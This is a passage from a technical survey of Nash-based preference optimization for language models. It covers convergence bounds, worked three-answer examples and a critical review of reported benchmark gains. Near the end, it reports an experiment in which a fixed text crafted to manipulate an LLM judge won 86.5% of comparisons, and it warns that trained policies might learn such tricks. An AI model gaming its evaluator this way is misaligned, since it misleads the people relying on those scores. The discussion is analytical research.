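where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. For three answers that start out equally likely, D is log 3, and the bound needs about 1,760 steps to hold every rival to 55%.

To use the average, a developer would have to store 1,760 language models and pick one for each prompt. Averaging their parameters would leave only one model to store, but the proof doesn't apply to that model. Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms with last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy itself approaches the target.

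### Playing against a mixture

Nash-MD, the algorithm in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, achieves this for the game with a KL penalty. It first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).

The mixture then serves as both the starting point of the step and the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix)).

In the A, B, C example, let π_ref give all three answers equally often, with τ = 0.1 and η = 1. The mixture has probabilities of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21, and the next policy has 0.50, 0.27 and 0.23. The distance from the Nash policy now falls from 0.070 to 0.061. Most of this drop comes from the pull towards π_ref, because starting from the mixture but playing against the current policy would give a distance of 0.062.

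The change of opponent matters more for the proof. At every step,

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²,

where π* is the Nash policy of the penalised game. The factor 1 − ητ reflects the pull towards the reference policy, and 2η² limits the damage from taking a step that is too large. If the step size shrinks as 2/(τ(t + 2)), the distance after T steps is at most

8/(τ²(T + 1)).

This bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps with τ = 0.1, but takes about 800,000 steps with τ = 0.01. A weak penalty makes the guarantee nearly useless for language models, although actual convergence may be faster than the bound implies. Unusually, the bound does not depend on the number of possible answers. A similar result from 2024, for play against the current policy, depends on the smallest non-zero probability that π_ref gives to any answer, which is practically zero for long texts.

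Nobody can apply these formulas to every possible text, so the version for neural networks uses a policy gradient. For each prompt, it samples an answer y from the policy and an answer y' from the mixture, has the preference model compare them, and changes the parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y | x) · (P(y ≻ y' | x) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))).

An answer with more than a 50% chance of winning becomes more likely, unless the policy already gives it far more often than π_ref does. Subtracting 1/2 from the win probability makes the updates less noisy without changing their average, so the method doesn't need a value model, unlike PPO.

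A separate parameter between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the reference policy, π_ref, in the opponent mixture. At 0 the policy plays against itself, and at 1 it plays only against π_ref. In the paper's summarisation experiment, values from 0.125 to 0.375 worked better than either extreme. Sampling exactly from the mixture is impossible because its normalising sum runs over all texts, so it has to be approximated. A variant called Nash-EMA avoids the mixture by playing against a moving average of the policy's past parameters.

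### Turning win rates into training losses

Several methods keep the basic step and try to make it practical. The simplest is SPO, from 2024, which samples several answers from the current policy, compares them, and uses each answer's win rate as its reward. It then trains the policy on these rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that this approach has the same weakness as the basic step, so only the average policy has a guarantee.

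SPO compares every pair of samples, so it would need much less compute with a General Preference Model, like the one in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), than with a pairwise model.

Other methods replace reinforcement learning with a loss, much as DPO does. Taking the logarithm of the basic step gives

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t,

where Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. SPPO, also from 2024, fits this equation by regression. It replaces log Z_t with η/2 and minimises

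[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]².

An answer that wins half the time should keep its probability, and one that wins more often should gain probability. In the example with η = 1, log Z_t is 0.505, so replacing it with 0.5 adds an error of only about 0.005. The error can be larger with bigger steps, up to η²/8. SPPO also introduces error by estimating each win rate from a limited number of comparisons.

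Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a third method from 2024, avoids approximating Z_t by working with pairs, since log Z_t cancels in the difference between two answers. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, describe how it works. Let d be the difference between the win rates of y and y' against π_t, and let u be the policy's version of that difference:

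u = (1/η) · [log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y')/π_t(y'))].

DNO minimises the cross-entropy

−σ(d) log σ(u) − σ(−d) log σ(−u),

which is lowest when u = d. For A and B in the example, d is 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20, so the target probability σ(d) is 55%. With exact updates, each policy beats the previous one by a margin that grows with the size of the step, but again only the average policy approaches the Nash policy.

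The practical version of DNO differs considerably from the theory. For each prompt, the current policy writes several answers and a stronger teacher model writes one more. An annotator, usually another language model, scores each answer. The method keeps only pairs of answers whose scores are far apart, adds some pairs from earlier rounds, and runs ordinary DPO with the current policy as the reference. Tsai and colleagues therefore describe it as an iterative, on-policy form of DPO that doesn't inherit the theory's guarantees.

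DPO treats the preferred answer as certain to win, whereas DNO's target, σ(d), depends on the difference d between the two answers' win rates. Since d is at most 1, the target can't exceed 73% unless one rescales the win rates. A more basic problem is that practical DNO uses scores on a fixed scale, which don't change with the policy. In a cycle, the best answer depends on what the policy currently does, so A's win rate should fall as C becomes more common. Because the scores don't reflect this, practical DNO may move towards the highest-rated answers, as reward maximisation would.

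### Learning from a single comparison

Estimating a win rate against a whole policy takes many comparisons per answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), show that one comparison per pair is enough. Their method targets the penalised game, starting each step from the same mixture as Nash-MD but playing against the current policy. For two answers from π_t, of which y_w wins and y_l loses, the loss is

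[log(π(y_w)/π_mix(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_mix(y_l)) − η/2]².

The INPO and DNO papers use η for the inverse of the step size, so the target appears in the INPO paper as 1/(2η).

The loss sets the same target for every winner, however strong the preference. In the A, B, C example with η = 1, A always beats B, so the target gap between them is 0.5, although their win rates differ by only 0.20. The target gaps between B and C and between C and A are also 0.5, and no policy can meet all three targets. Minimizing the squared loss averages each answer's results against answers drawn from π_t, so each answer is scored by its win rate against that policy. The fitted gap between A and B is then exactly 0.20, the difference between their win rates.

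This works only if both answers are independent samples from the current policy, because old data or deliberately chosen pairs change the averages. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026), which builds on INPO, samples five answers per prompt and trains on the best and the worst. This gives a clearer training signal, but the result that justifies the loss no longer applies.

With η = 1/τ, the mixture is simply π_ref, and the loss becomes

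[log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) − 1/(2τ)]².

This is the identity preference optimisation (IPO) loss, from 2023. Unlike the DPO loss, it penalises gaps that are too wide as well as too narrow. With τ = 0.1, for example, the target gap is 5. In its original offline form, IPO trains the model to beat a fixed opponent, the policy that supplied the data, rather than to reach a Nash policy.

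Online IPO samples the answers from the current policy throughout training. The policy can stop changing only when its log-ratios match the win rates against the current policy divided by τ, which is the condition that defines the Nash policy of the penalised game. Training may not reach that point, because the policy can circle around it instead.

### What the KL penalty costs

The penalised solution can lose to other policies much more than half the time. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, but π_ref gives A only 10% of the time. The unpenalised Nash policy always gives A. With τ = 0.1, the penalised policy gives A 45% of the time and loses 61% of comparisons with the unpenalised one.

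A smaller τ would reduce this gap but also slow convergence. MPO (Wang and colleagues) and COMAL (Liu and colleagues) instead keep τ fixed and update the reference policy. Both methods solve the penalised game, make the solution the new reference policy, and solve the game again. In the example, the policy gives A 45% of the time after the first round, 86% after the second and 98% after the third. The rival's win rate falls from 61% to 53% and then to 50.4%.

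Liu and colleagues tested this idea on a cycle in which judges prefer B to A 90% of the time, C to B 90% and A to C 80%. The Nash policy chooses A and C 36% of the time each and B 27%. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO circled away from this policy. INPO converged to the solution of the penalised game, while COMAL reached the Nash policy itself.

They also prove that, for any τ, a round of COMAL never moves the policy further from the Nash policy. The policy converges even if rounds are not solved exactly, as long as each round makes enough progress. But the theorem assumes that some Nash policy gives a positive probability to every answer the initial model can produce. For a language model, these answers include strings of nonsense, which lose to almost any sensible answer, so a Nash policy gives them zero probability. The assumption also fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner, although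 the 70% example shows that the method can still work in that case.

MPO's solver adds two penalties to each step, one for moving away from the reference policy and one for moving away from the latest policy. In theory, the policy's distance from the solution of the penalised game shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ητ per step. Since it is hard to tell when the policy has reached that solution, MPO updates the reference policy after a set number of steps.

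The version of MPO for language models saves memory by using the reference policy as the opponent too. Between moves, the policy therefore trains against a fixed opponent and isn't solving a game. If training ran to its optimum before each move, the result would be

π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_ref)/τ),

which is the basic self-play step with η = 1/τ. In a Condorcet cycle, that step can spiral outwards. Wang and colleagues stop earlier and move the reference often, which may avoid the problem, but their convergence theorem covers a version in which both players keep learning.

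Moving the reference also weakens the protection that the penalty provided. Each round limits how far the policy can move, but the changes add up, and after several rounds the policy may write text unlike anything the preference model was trained on. To address this worry, Liu and colleagues tested COMAL on mathematics, knowledge and coding, where its scores stayed close to those of the other methods.

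### Looking one step ahead

The basic step circles because it responds to the opponent's current policy. In self-play the opponent is about to make the same update, so responding to a prediction of that update can work better. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) does this by taking each step twice. It first computes a trial policy by playing against π_t, then returns to π_t and repeats the step with the trial policy as the opponent.

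In the A, B, C example with η = 1 and no penalty, the trial policy has probabilities of 0.52, 0.26 and 0.22, as before. A's win rate against this policy is 0.52 instead of 0.55, and C's is 0.63 instead of 0.60. The second step gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23, and the distance from the Nash policy falls from 0.070 to 0.066. With the first step alone, the distance rose to 0.075.

With a KL penalty and exact updates, Zhou and colleagues prove that the distance after T steps is at most (1 − ητ)^T times the initial distance. This holds for

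η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1),

where n is the number of possible answers. With three answers and τ = 0.01, each step removes about 0.14% of the distance, compared with 0.01% under the corresponding theorem for the solver inside COMAL. With 10,000 answers, however, the EGPO theorem guarantees only 0.00005% per step, and a language model has vastly more possible answers than that. The solver's theorem doesn't depend on n.

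Zhou and colleagues also allow for noisy win rates. Noise doesn't change the rate of convergence, but it stops the policy at a distance from the solution that grows with the variance of the noise.

Their version for neural networks tackles another source of error. INPO and similar methods define the next policy as the one that minimises a loss, but in practice training takes only a limited number of gradient steps towards it, and the errors accumulate over rounds. EGPO uses a form of the IPO loss in which a single gradient step reproduces the theoretical update. For answers y and y' and an opponent's answer y'', the loss is

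[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y')/π_ref(y')) − (I(y,y'') − I(y',y''))/τ]²,

where I is 1 if the judge prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise. In the first half of each update y'' comes from the current policy, and in the second half it comes from the trial policy.

The equivalence requires y and y' to be sampled uniformly from all possible answers, but such samples would nearly always be gibberish. Zhou and colleagues approximate this by sampling each token from the ten most likely, with increased randomness. The resulting distribution is more varied than that of ordinary sampling but still far from uniform. The method also needs new answers and comparisons for both halves of each update.

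ONPO, by the team behind INPO, makes a cheaper prediction. It assumes that win rates will keep changing as they did in the last step. The update amounts to

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · [2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})]).

If an answer's win rate has risen from 0.50 to 0.55, ONPO uses 0.60. To do this, it trains two policies on the same comparisons in each round: a base policy and the policy that generates the next answers. It trains both with a squared loss whose target is η/2, as in INPO.

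For exact updates, the bound on a rival's advantage over the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. In the three-answer case, about 40 steps are enough to ensure that no rival beats the average policy more than 55% of the time, compared with 1,760 for the basic step. The result doesn't extend to the last policy, which Zhang and colleagues use in practice. They also leave out the KL penalty, arguing that each update already stays close to the previous policy, but a series of small steps can end far from the starting point.

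### Several opponents at once

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO), argue that training against one opponent makes a policy oscillate and that a population of opponents would steady it. In their update, each of n players starts from the geometric mean of the other players' policies and favours answers with a high average win rate against them:

π_i(y) ∝ [∏_{j≠i} π_j(y)]^(1/(n−1)) · exp(η · average of P(y ≻ π_j) over j ≠ i).

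In the main practical version, the opponents are weighted combinations of earlier versions of the same policy.

A policy's average win rate against several opponents equals its win rate against one opponent that picks among them at random. An ordinary Nash policy therefore remains an equilibrium when a policy is compared with each opponent separately, as in Cai and Zheng's game. Wu and colleagues start from a game in which judges pick the best of several answers, but replace it with pairwise comparisons when they derive the update.

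The training loss they propose narrows the difference further. It has the same form as INPO's, with the geometric mean of the opponents in place of π_mix, and both answers in each comparison come from the current policy. By the averaging argument for INPO, these comparisons measure win rates against the current policy, not the earlier ones. As written, the loss uses the earlier policies only as an anchor that slows the policy's movement. This may well make training steadier, but it doesn't require the policy to beat a population of opponents.

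As with SPO, the guarantee covers only the average policy. Wu and colleagues also describe a version in which a different judge evaluates each player, but they offer no guarantee for it.

### Guarantees and actual training runs

The table lists what each method uses and its theoretical guarantee when every update is exact. "Average" means the guarantee applies only to a mixture of all the policies from training. The last column leaves out the judge and the policy being trained.

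| Method | Opponent | Training signal | Guarantee | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Current policy | Reinforcement learning on win rates | Average, no penalty | None |
| SPPO | Current policy | Squared loss on one answer's log-ratio | Average, no penalty | Copy of current policy |
| DNO | Current policy | Cross-entropy on win-rate differences | Average, no penalty | Copy of current policy |
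| Nash-MD | Mixture of current and reference policies | Policy gradient | Last policy, with penalty | Reference policy |
| Online IPO | Current policy | Squared loss on pairs | Last policy, with penalty | Reference policy |
| INPO | Current policy | Squared loss on pairs | Last policy, with penalty | Reference policy, copy of current policy |
| MPO | Recent copy of the policy | Policy gradient | Last policy, no penalty | The recent copy |
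| COMAL | Current policy | INPO's loss | Last policy, no penalty | Moving reference, copy of current policy |
| EGPO | Current policy, then trial policy | Squared loss on pairs | Last policy, with penalty | Reference policy, trial policy |
| ONPO | Current policy | Two squared losses on pairs | Average, no penalty | Base policy |
| MNPO | Several earlier policies | Squared loss on pairs | Average, no penalty | Several earlier policies |

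Methods that train on a fixed batch in each round can compute the other models' log-probabilities in advance and store them, so these models don't all have to be in memory at once.

Actual runs are far shorter than the theorems require; INPO's main experiment had only three rounds. Its theorem gives an upper bound on the distance from the penalised solution, but that bound is at least 32/(τ²(T + 1)). For τ = 0.1 and T = 3, it is at least 800, which is too large to be useful. The theorem also assumes that the policy's log-ratios to π_ref stay within a fixed limit throughout training, and Zhou and colleagues point out that this is hard to verify.

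COMAL ran for 18 rounds and updated the reference policy every six. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the first six rounds used η = 500 and a τ of about 0.0007, although the theorem for COMAL's solver allows an η of at most 0.0013 at that τ. In the A, B, C example, an exact step with η = 500 would put almost all of the policy's probability on C. Each round covers only about 10,000 prompts, so the limited training on each batch presumably restricts the policy's change more than the formula does. Later rounds used η = 10 because INPO and iterative IPO had deteriorated rapidly after the sixth round with the larger η.

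## Do Nash-based methods train better models?

Nash-based training usually produces a model that beats the one it started from, often by a wide margin, but it is harder to show that the Nash objective caused the improvement. These methods also train on fresh answers from the current policy, rely on strong language models as judges, and sometimes add answers from a stronger model. Any of these could also improve a model trained on an ordinary reward.

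### The first comparison with reward training

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* tested its methods on summarising Reddit posts. The researchers trained a reward model and a pairwise preference model, each with 3 billion parameters, on about 93,000 human comparisons. They then trained one policy with the reward model and several others with the preference model, each for 10,000 steps from the same reference policy. For each pair of policies, PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compared 2,000 pairs of summaries, so the margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points.

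The Nash-MD policies differ in the weight of the reference policy in the mixture they train against:

| Policy | Wins against the reward-trained policy | Wins against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained | – | 99.0% |
| Self-play (weight 0) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
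| Nash-MD, weight 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| Nash-MD, weight 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| Fixed opponent (weight 1) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

Nash-MD with a weight of 0.125 beat every other policy in the study. But only two of the six Nash-MD settings were clearly ahead of reward training, and two were clearly behind. A weight of 0.25 did worse than the weights on either side of it, which suggests that results may vary by several points between training runs. The pairwise model was also slightly more accurate than the reward model, peaking at about 78% on test comparisons against 76%. The paper says that the two approaches are difficult to compare fairly because they rely on different models, and that it doesn't aim to show that either is superior.

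The table also shows that results against a fixed opponent can be misleading. The best Nash-MD policy did slightly worse against the reference policy than the reward-trained policy did, but it won 60% of direct comparisons with the reward-trained policy. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the two results against the reference policy would predict only 36%.

The choice of judge mattered even more. When the judge was the preference model from training, with the KL terms included, self-play beat the reward-trained policy 74.1% of the time and the best Nash-MD policy beat it 76.9% of the time. With PaLM 2 as the judge, self-play's lead disappeared. The KL terms may explain part of the drop, but the self-play policy had also been trained on the preference model's judgments, unlike the reward-trained policy.

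Zhou and colleagues report that EGPO, the one-step lookahead method, beats other Nash-based methods after the same number of epochs. However, they measured win rates with the same preference that defines the game, so their result indicates that EGPO solves its game better but doesn't show that people would prefer its answers.

### An independent test of Direct Nash Optimization

Tsai and colleagues at the chip-design software company Synopsys re-implemented the practical version of DNO. In 2024, they used it to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 on about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, divided among three rounds. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote one answer, then rated it and the policy's five answers from 0 to 6. The researchers paired each answer rated 5 or 6 with every answer rated at least two points lower. A one-point lead was enough when the policy's answer beat GPT-4o's,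 because GPT-4o tends to favour its own answers.

They tested the models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, but with GPT-4o in place of GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| … after offline DPO | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| … after one round of DNO | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
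| … after three rounds of DNO | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.4% | 39.9% | 1,873 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| … after offline DPO | 7.1% | 5.9% | 1,465 |
| … after three rounds of DNO | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct v0.1 | 23.1% | 18.8% | 1,464 |

The final Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one, so the judge rated the two about equally. It also scored higher than a Llama model almost nine times its size. Mistral improved too, but its answers became more than five times as long.

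Tsai and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o as the rater with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for the Llama model and Mistral Large 2 for the Mistral model. The Llama model's length-controlled win rate was 40.1%, which preserves 62% of its gain, and the Mistral model's was 16.3%, which preserves 82%. They did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs, so only the ratings are known to come from open-weight models.

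The gains are large, but they come from a single training run per setting. They are also weak evidence for the Nash objective, because practical DNO is effectively iterative DPO on fixed ratings. Tsai and colleagues did not test whether it handles cyclic preferences.

### Which parts of DNO mattered?

To find out what produced the gains, Tsai and colleagues removed or changed one part of the procedure at a time. They used a separate setup for these runs, so the full version scores slightly lower than before:

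| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNO | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No answers from GPT-4o | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always counts as better | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs in which GPT-4o's answer is rated better | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Each of the four changes lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6 to 9 points, but three of them moved the raw win rate by less than a point. Nearly all of the apparent loss in those three cases therefore comes from the correction for length.

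That correction is meant to count against long answers, but here it raised the score of the version with the longest ones and lowered all the others. Tsai and colleagues say they have not validated it for answers this long.

The evidence for replaying earlier pairs is somewhat stronger. When both versions started from a model first trained to imitate highly rated answers, DNO without the earlier pairs scored 9.9 points below full DNO when scores were controlled for length, and 3.5 points below when they were not.

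The number of answers sampled from the policy made little difference. The length-controlled win rate was 44.9% with one answer per prompt and 43.9% with five, even though the one-answer run used only a tenth as many training pairs. In that run, every pair consisted of an answer from the policy and one from GPT-4o, so the policy was never compared with itself and there was no self-play in the ordinary sense.

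Differences in implementation were as large as many of these effects. A separate set of runs varied the minimum gap between ratings, using different scripts and a limit on training steps. The version with the usual two-point gap scored 37.7%, about 6 percentage points below full DNO. Changing the learning rate between the two values tested shifted the win rate against an older GPT-4 model by 5 to 10 percentage points. The researchers' versions of SPPO and on-policy DPO ended below the starting model, at 31.3% and 29.9%, but they draw no conclusion about either method because they had tuned only the learning rate. Comparing a new method with a poorly tuned rival can easily produce a difference this large.

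### Changing only the preference model

Huang and colleagues came closer to isolating the value of modelling cycles by keeping the training algorithm, SPPO, fixed and changing the preference model that supplied the win rates. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy for three rounds, with five answers per prompt, using a Bradley-Terry reward, a General Preference Model (GPM) or the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which adds a reward to GPM's vectors.

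They also tested HRC with their own algorithm, DSPPO, which changes the balance between HRC's two parts from round to round. The table shows the results after the third round, with each preference model built once on Gemma-2B and once on Llama-3.1-8B. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

| Preference model and algorithm | AlpacaEval, Gemma-2B | AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B | Arena-Hard, Gemma-2B | Arena-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B |
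|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.13% | 33.13% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.08% | 40.56% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.25% | 41.14% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.00% | 40.62% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.75% | 41.90% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

A plain Bradley-Terry reward produces most of the improvement over the starting model. Replacing it with GPM adds 0.2 or 0.6 points on AlpacaEval. That is far less than the sampling error of a single evaluation, which Tsai and colleagues put at up to 1.9 points for a raw win rate. On Arena-Hard, GPM gains about a point with one base model and loses 2.5 with the other. HRC adds almost 3 points on AlpacaEval when built on Gemma-2B, but nothing when built on Llama-3.1-8B.

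The best policy was trained with the smaller preference model, even though HRC was about 14 points more accurate on RewardBench 2 when built on the larger one, Llama-3.1-8B. Some unknown factor, perhaps chance, therefore had more effect than that gap in accuracy, so a lead of one or two points for any preference model is weak evidence that it is better.

Tests by GPM's own developers show how controlling for answer length can reverse a result. The developers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO and a related method, using GPM or Bradley-Terry preference models of two sizes. After three rounds, the GPM-trained policies had higher raw win rates in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. But they also wrote longer answers, and their length-controlled win rates were lower in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

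#### How much does the cyclic part contribute?

DSPPO is the most successful method in Huang and colleagues' table, but not because it makes heavy use of cycles. In round t it computes the preference score as

(1 + λ/√t) · ranking part + (1 − λ/√t) · cyclic part.

With the paper's setting of λ = 1, the ranking part has a weight of 2 in the first round and the cyclic part has a weight of zero. The weights are 1.71 and 0.29 in the second round, and 1.58 and 0.42 in the third. Training stops there, so the cyclic part never reaches half of its normal weight.

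Huang and colleagues also varied λ, using the preference model built on Llama-3.1-8B. With λ = −1, which ignores the ranking part in the first round, the length-controlled win rate was 38.7%. It was 40.6% with λ = 0, which is ordinary SPPO, and 41.9% with λ = 1. With λ = 2, the weight of the cyclic part is negative in all three rounds, so the policy trains on reversed cycles. The win rate was still 40.2%, only 0.4 points below ordinary SPPO.

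Reversing the cyclic preferences lowered the raw win rate by only 2 points, from 46.3% to 44.3%, which suggests they didn't help much on these prompts. The cyclic part may still have some value, though it may also contain part of the ranking. Huang and colleagues attribute DSPPO's success to learning a general ranking before finer distinctions. A simpler explanation is that the ranking part contains most of the useful signal and benefits from a higher weight.

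### Why can't published scores be ranked?

SimPO, from 2024, is a variant of DPO that gives each answer a single score, its average log-probability per token. According to Tsai and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with SimPO scored 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0. They also cite 42.6% for INPO with a pairwise preference model. HRC with DSPPO reached 44.75%, and DNO reached 45.3%.

These four results are within three points of one another, but they come from different tests:

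- SimPO started from a model that its developer had already trained to be a helpful assistant, while INPO started from a version of Llama-3-8B with only instruction tuning.
- SimPO's score comes from the public leaderboard, where GPT-4 Turbo is both opponent and judge. DNO's runs used GPT-4o for both.
- DSPPO's opponent was GPT-4 Turbo, but the judge was the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Comparing gains over the starting model doesn't solve the problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 23% in the GPM paper's tests, so SimPO, which uses a single score, gained about 22 points, compared with 14 for DNO and 12 for DSPPO. But SimPO's model also started lowest, and a point under one judge isn't worth the same as a point under another.

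A policy's measured win rate depends on which model judges it. When Huang and colleagues had three models judge the same HRC policy, its length-controlled win rate was 36.1% with GPT-4.1, 41.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 46.1% with GPT-5-mini. This 10-point range is several times larger than the differences between the methods they compared. But all three judges ranked the methods in the same order, so comparisons within one study are more trustworthy than comparisons between studies.

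One person also judged 500 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 88% of them. Human annotators agree with each other 66% of the time on open-ended tasks, so these pairs may have been unusually easy.

### Judges that favour related models

A judge can also favour models trained on data it generated, an effect known as preference leakage. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the preference leakage score averaged about 24% when the same model generated the training data and judged the results. The score was about 3% to 9% when the generator and judge were different models from the same family.

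In the main DNO runs, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, rated all the answers, and served as both opponent and judge in the final test. Its own answers were the preferred ones in 23% to 67% of the new pairs in each round. Some of the measured gain may therefore reflect a closer resemblance to GPT-4o. The runs with open-weight raters are only a partial check, because GPT-4o still judged the final models. We can't correct for this by subtracting the 24 points found in the leakage study, because that study used other models and tasks.

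A model can score highly without giving good answers. Tsai and colleagues cite an extreme case, a 2025 experiment in which a "model" returned the same text for every instruction. The text was written to manipulate the judge, and the "model" reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. None of the trained models discussed here is known to exploit the judge in this way. But a policy that trains for many rounds on a language model's verdicts could accidentally learn weaker versions of the same trick, and a similar judge in the final test might not detect them.

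### Fresh answers and better teachers

Part of the advantage of Nash-based methods over offline DPO probably comes from training on fresh answers, which the model generates during training. Tsai and colleagues cite one study suggesting that sampling from the current policy is the deciding factor in the success of on-policy training. Another found that refreshing the answers every few updates works about as well as refreshing them continuously, and much better than offline training. An ordinary reward model can score fresh answers too, so these gains don't require a Nash objective.

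The DNO runs don't settle this question. After three rounds of training on fresh answers, without GPT-4o's contributions, Llama reached 37.0%, the same as with offline DPO. However, the two runs used different data and amounts of training. Tsai and colleagues suggest a better control, running offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round with the same number of updates. If it matched three rounds of DNO, the later rounds would add nothing.

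The comparison also needs a control for the teacher's influence. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which simply imitating GPT-4's answers outperformed the more elaborate AI-feedback pipelines it tested. They did not test imitation of GPT-4o themselves. Their imitation baseline, which reached 33.7%, was trained on UltraFeedback's older and often weaker answers.

Fresh answers also have a limit, because a policy can only learn from answers that it sometimes writes. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that this can make INPO extremely slow when the KL penalty is weak. In the example they construct, if the total number of samples is at most

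(δ/4) · e^(1/(4τ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy stays a fixed distance from equilibrium throughout training. For τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, that is about 9 billion samples. For τ = 0.1 it is fewer than two, so the result matters only for weak penalties. It also describes a worst case rather than typical training.

Answers from a stronger model may help because they expose the policy to answers it would rarely write. Nan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a stronger model. It trains a second policy to look for opponents that reveal gaps in what the first has learned, and compares answers from both. They report that a practical version, DENPO, consistently outperformed reward-based and Nash-based baselines on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same amount of compute. If other researchers confirm this, it would suggest that better exploration matters more than small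 changes to the loss.

### A test that could separate the explanations

A convincing experiment would start with human comparisons on prompts known to produce disagreement or cyclic preferences. Researchers would train a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise model on the same comparisons, then use each to train a policy with the same self-play algorithm. The starting model, prompts, number of samples, computing budget and tuning effort would be the same. A third policy, trained on the Bradley-Terry reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, would show whether self-play makes a difference. Huang and colleagues' comparison has part of this design, but it used ordinary prompts and relied almost entirely on language models as judges.

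Comparing the finished policies head to head would not be enough. In the three-person Condorcet cycle, a reward-trained policy that always gives A would tie with the Nash policy, even though the two differ. Comparing each policy with a fixed outside opponent, as AlpacaEval does, might not reveal the difference either.

The difference appears only against an opponent that exploits a policy's weaknesses, such as one that always gives C, which beats A 67% of the time. To measure the difference, researchers would have to freeze each policy, train a new opponent to beat it, and ask people to judge the results.

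Head-to-head comparisons are still useful when a Condorcet winner exists but the reward doesn't rank it first. In the earlier example, where reward training can choose B even though 55% of judges prefer A, the Nash policy would win such a comparison.

The number of human judgements such a study needs depends on the choice of prompts. If every prompt had a cycle like the one in the example, about 70 judgements would usually be enough to detect the reward-trained policy's weakness. If only 8% of prompts had one, the policy's average loss against the trained opponent would shrink from 17 points to 1.3, and detecting it would take about 11,000 judgements. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which were not selected for having cycles.
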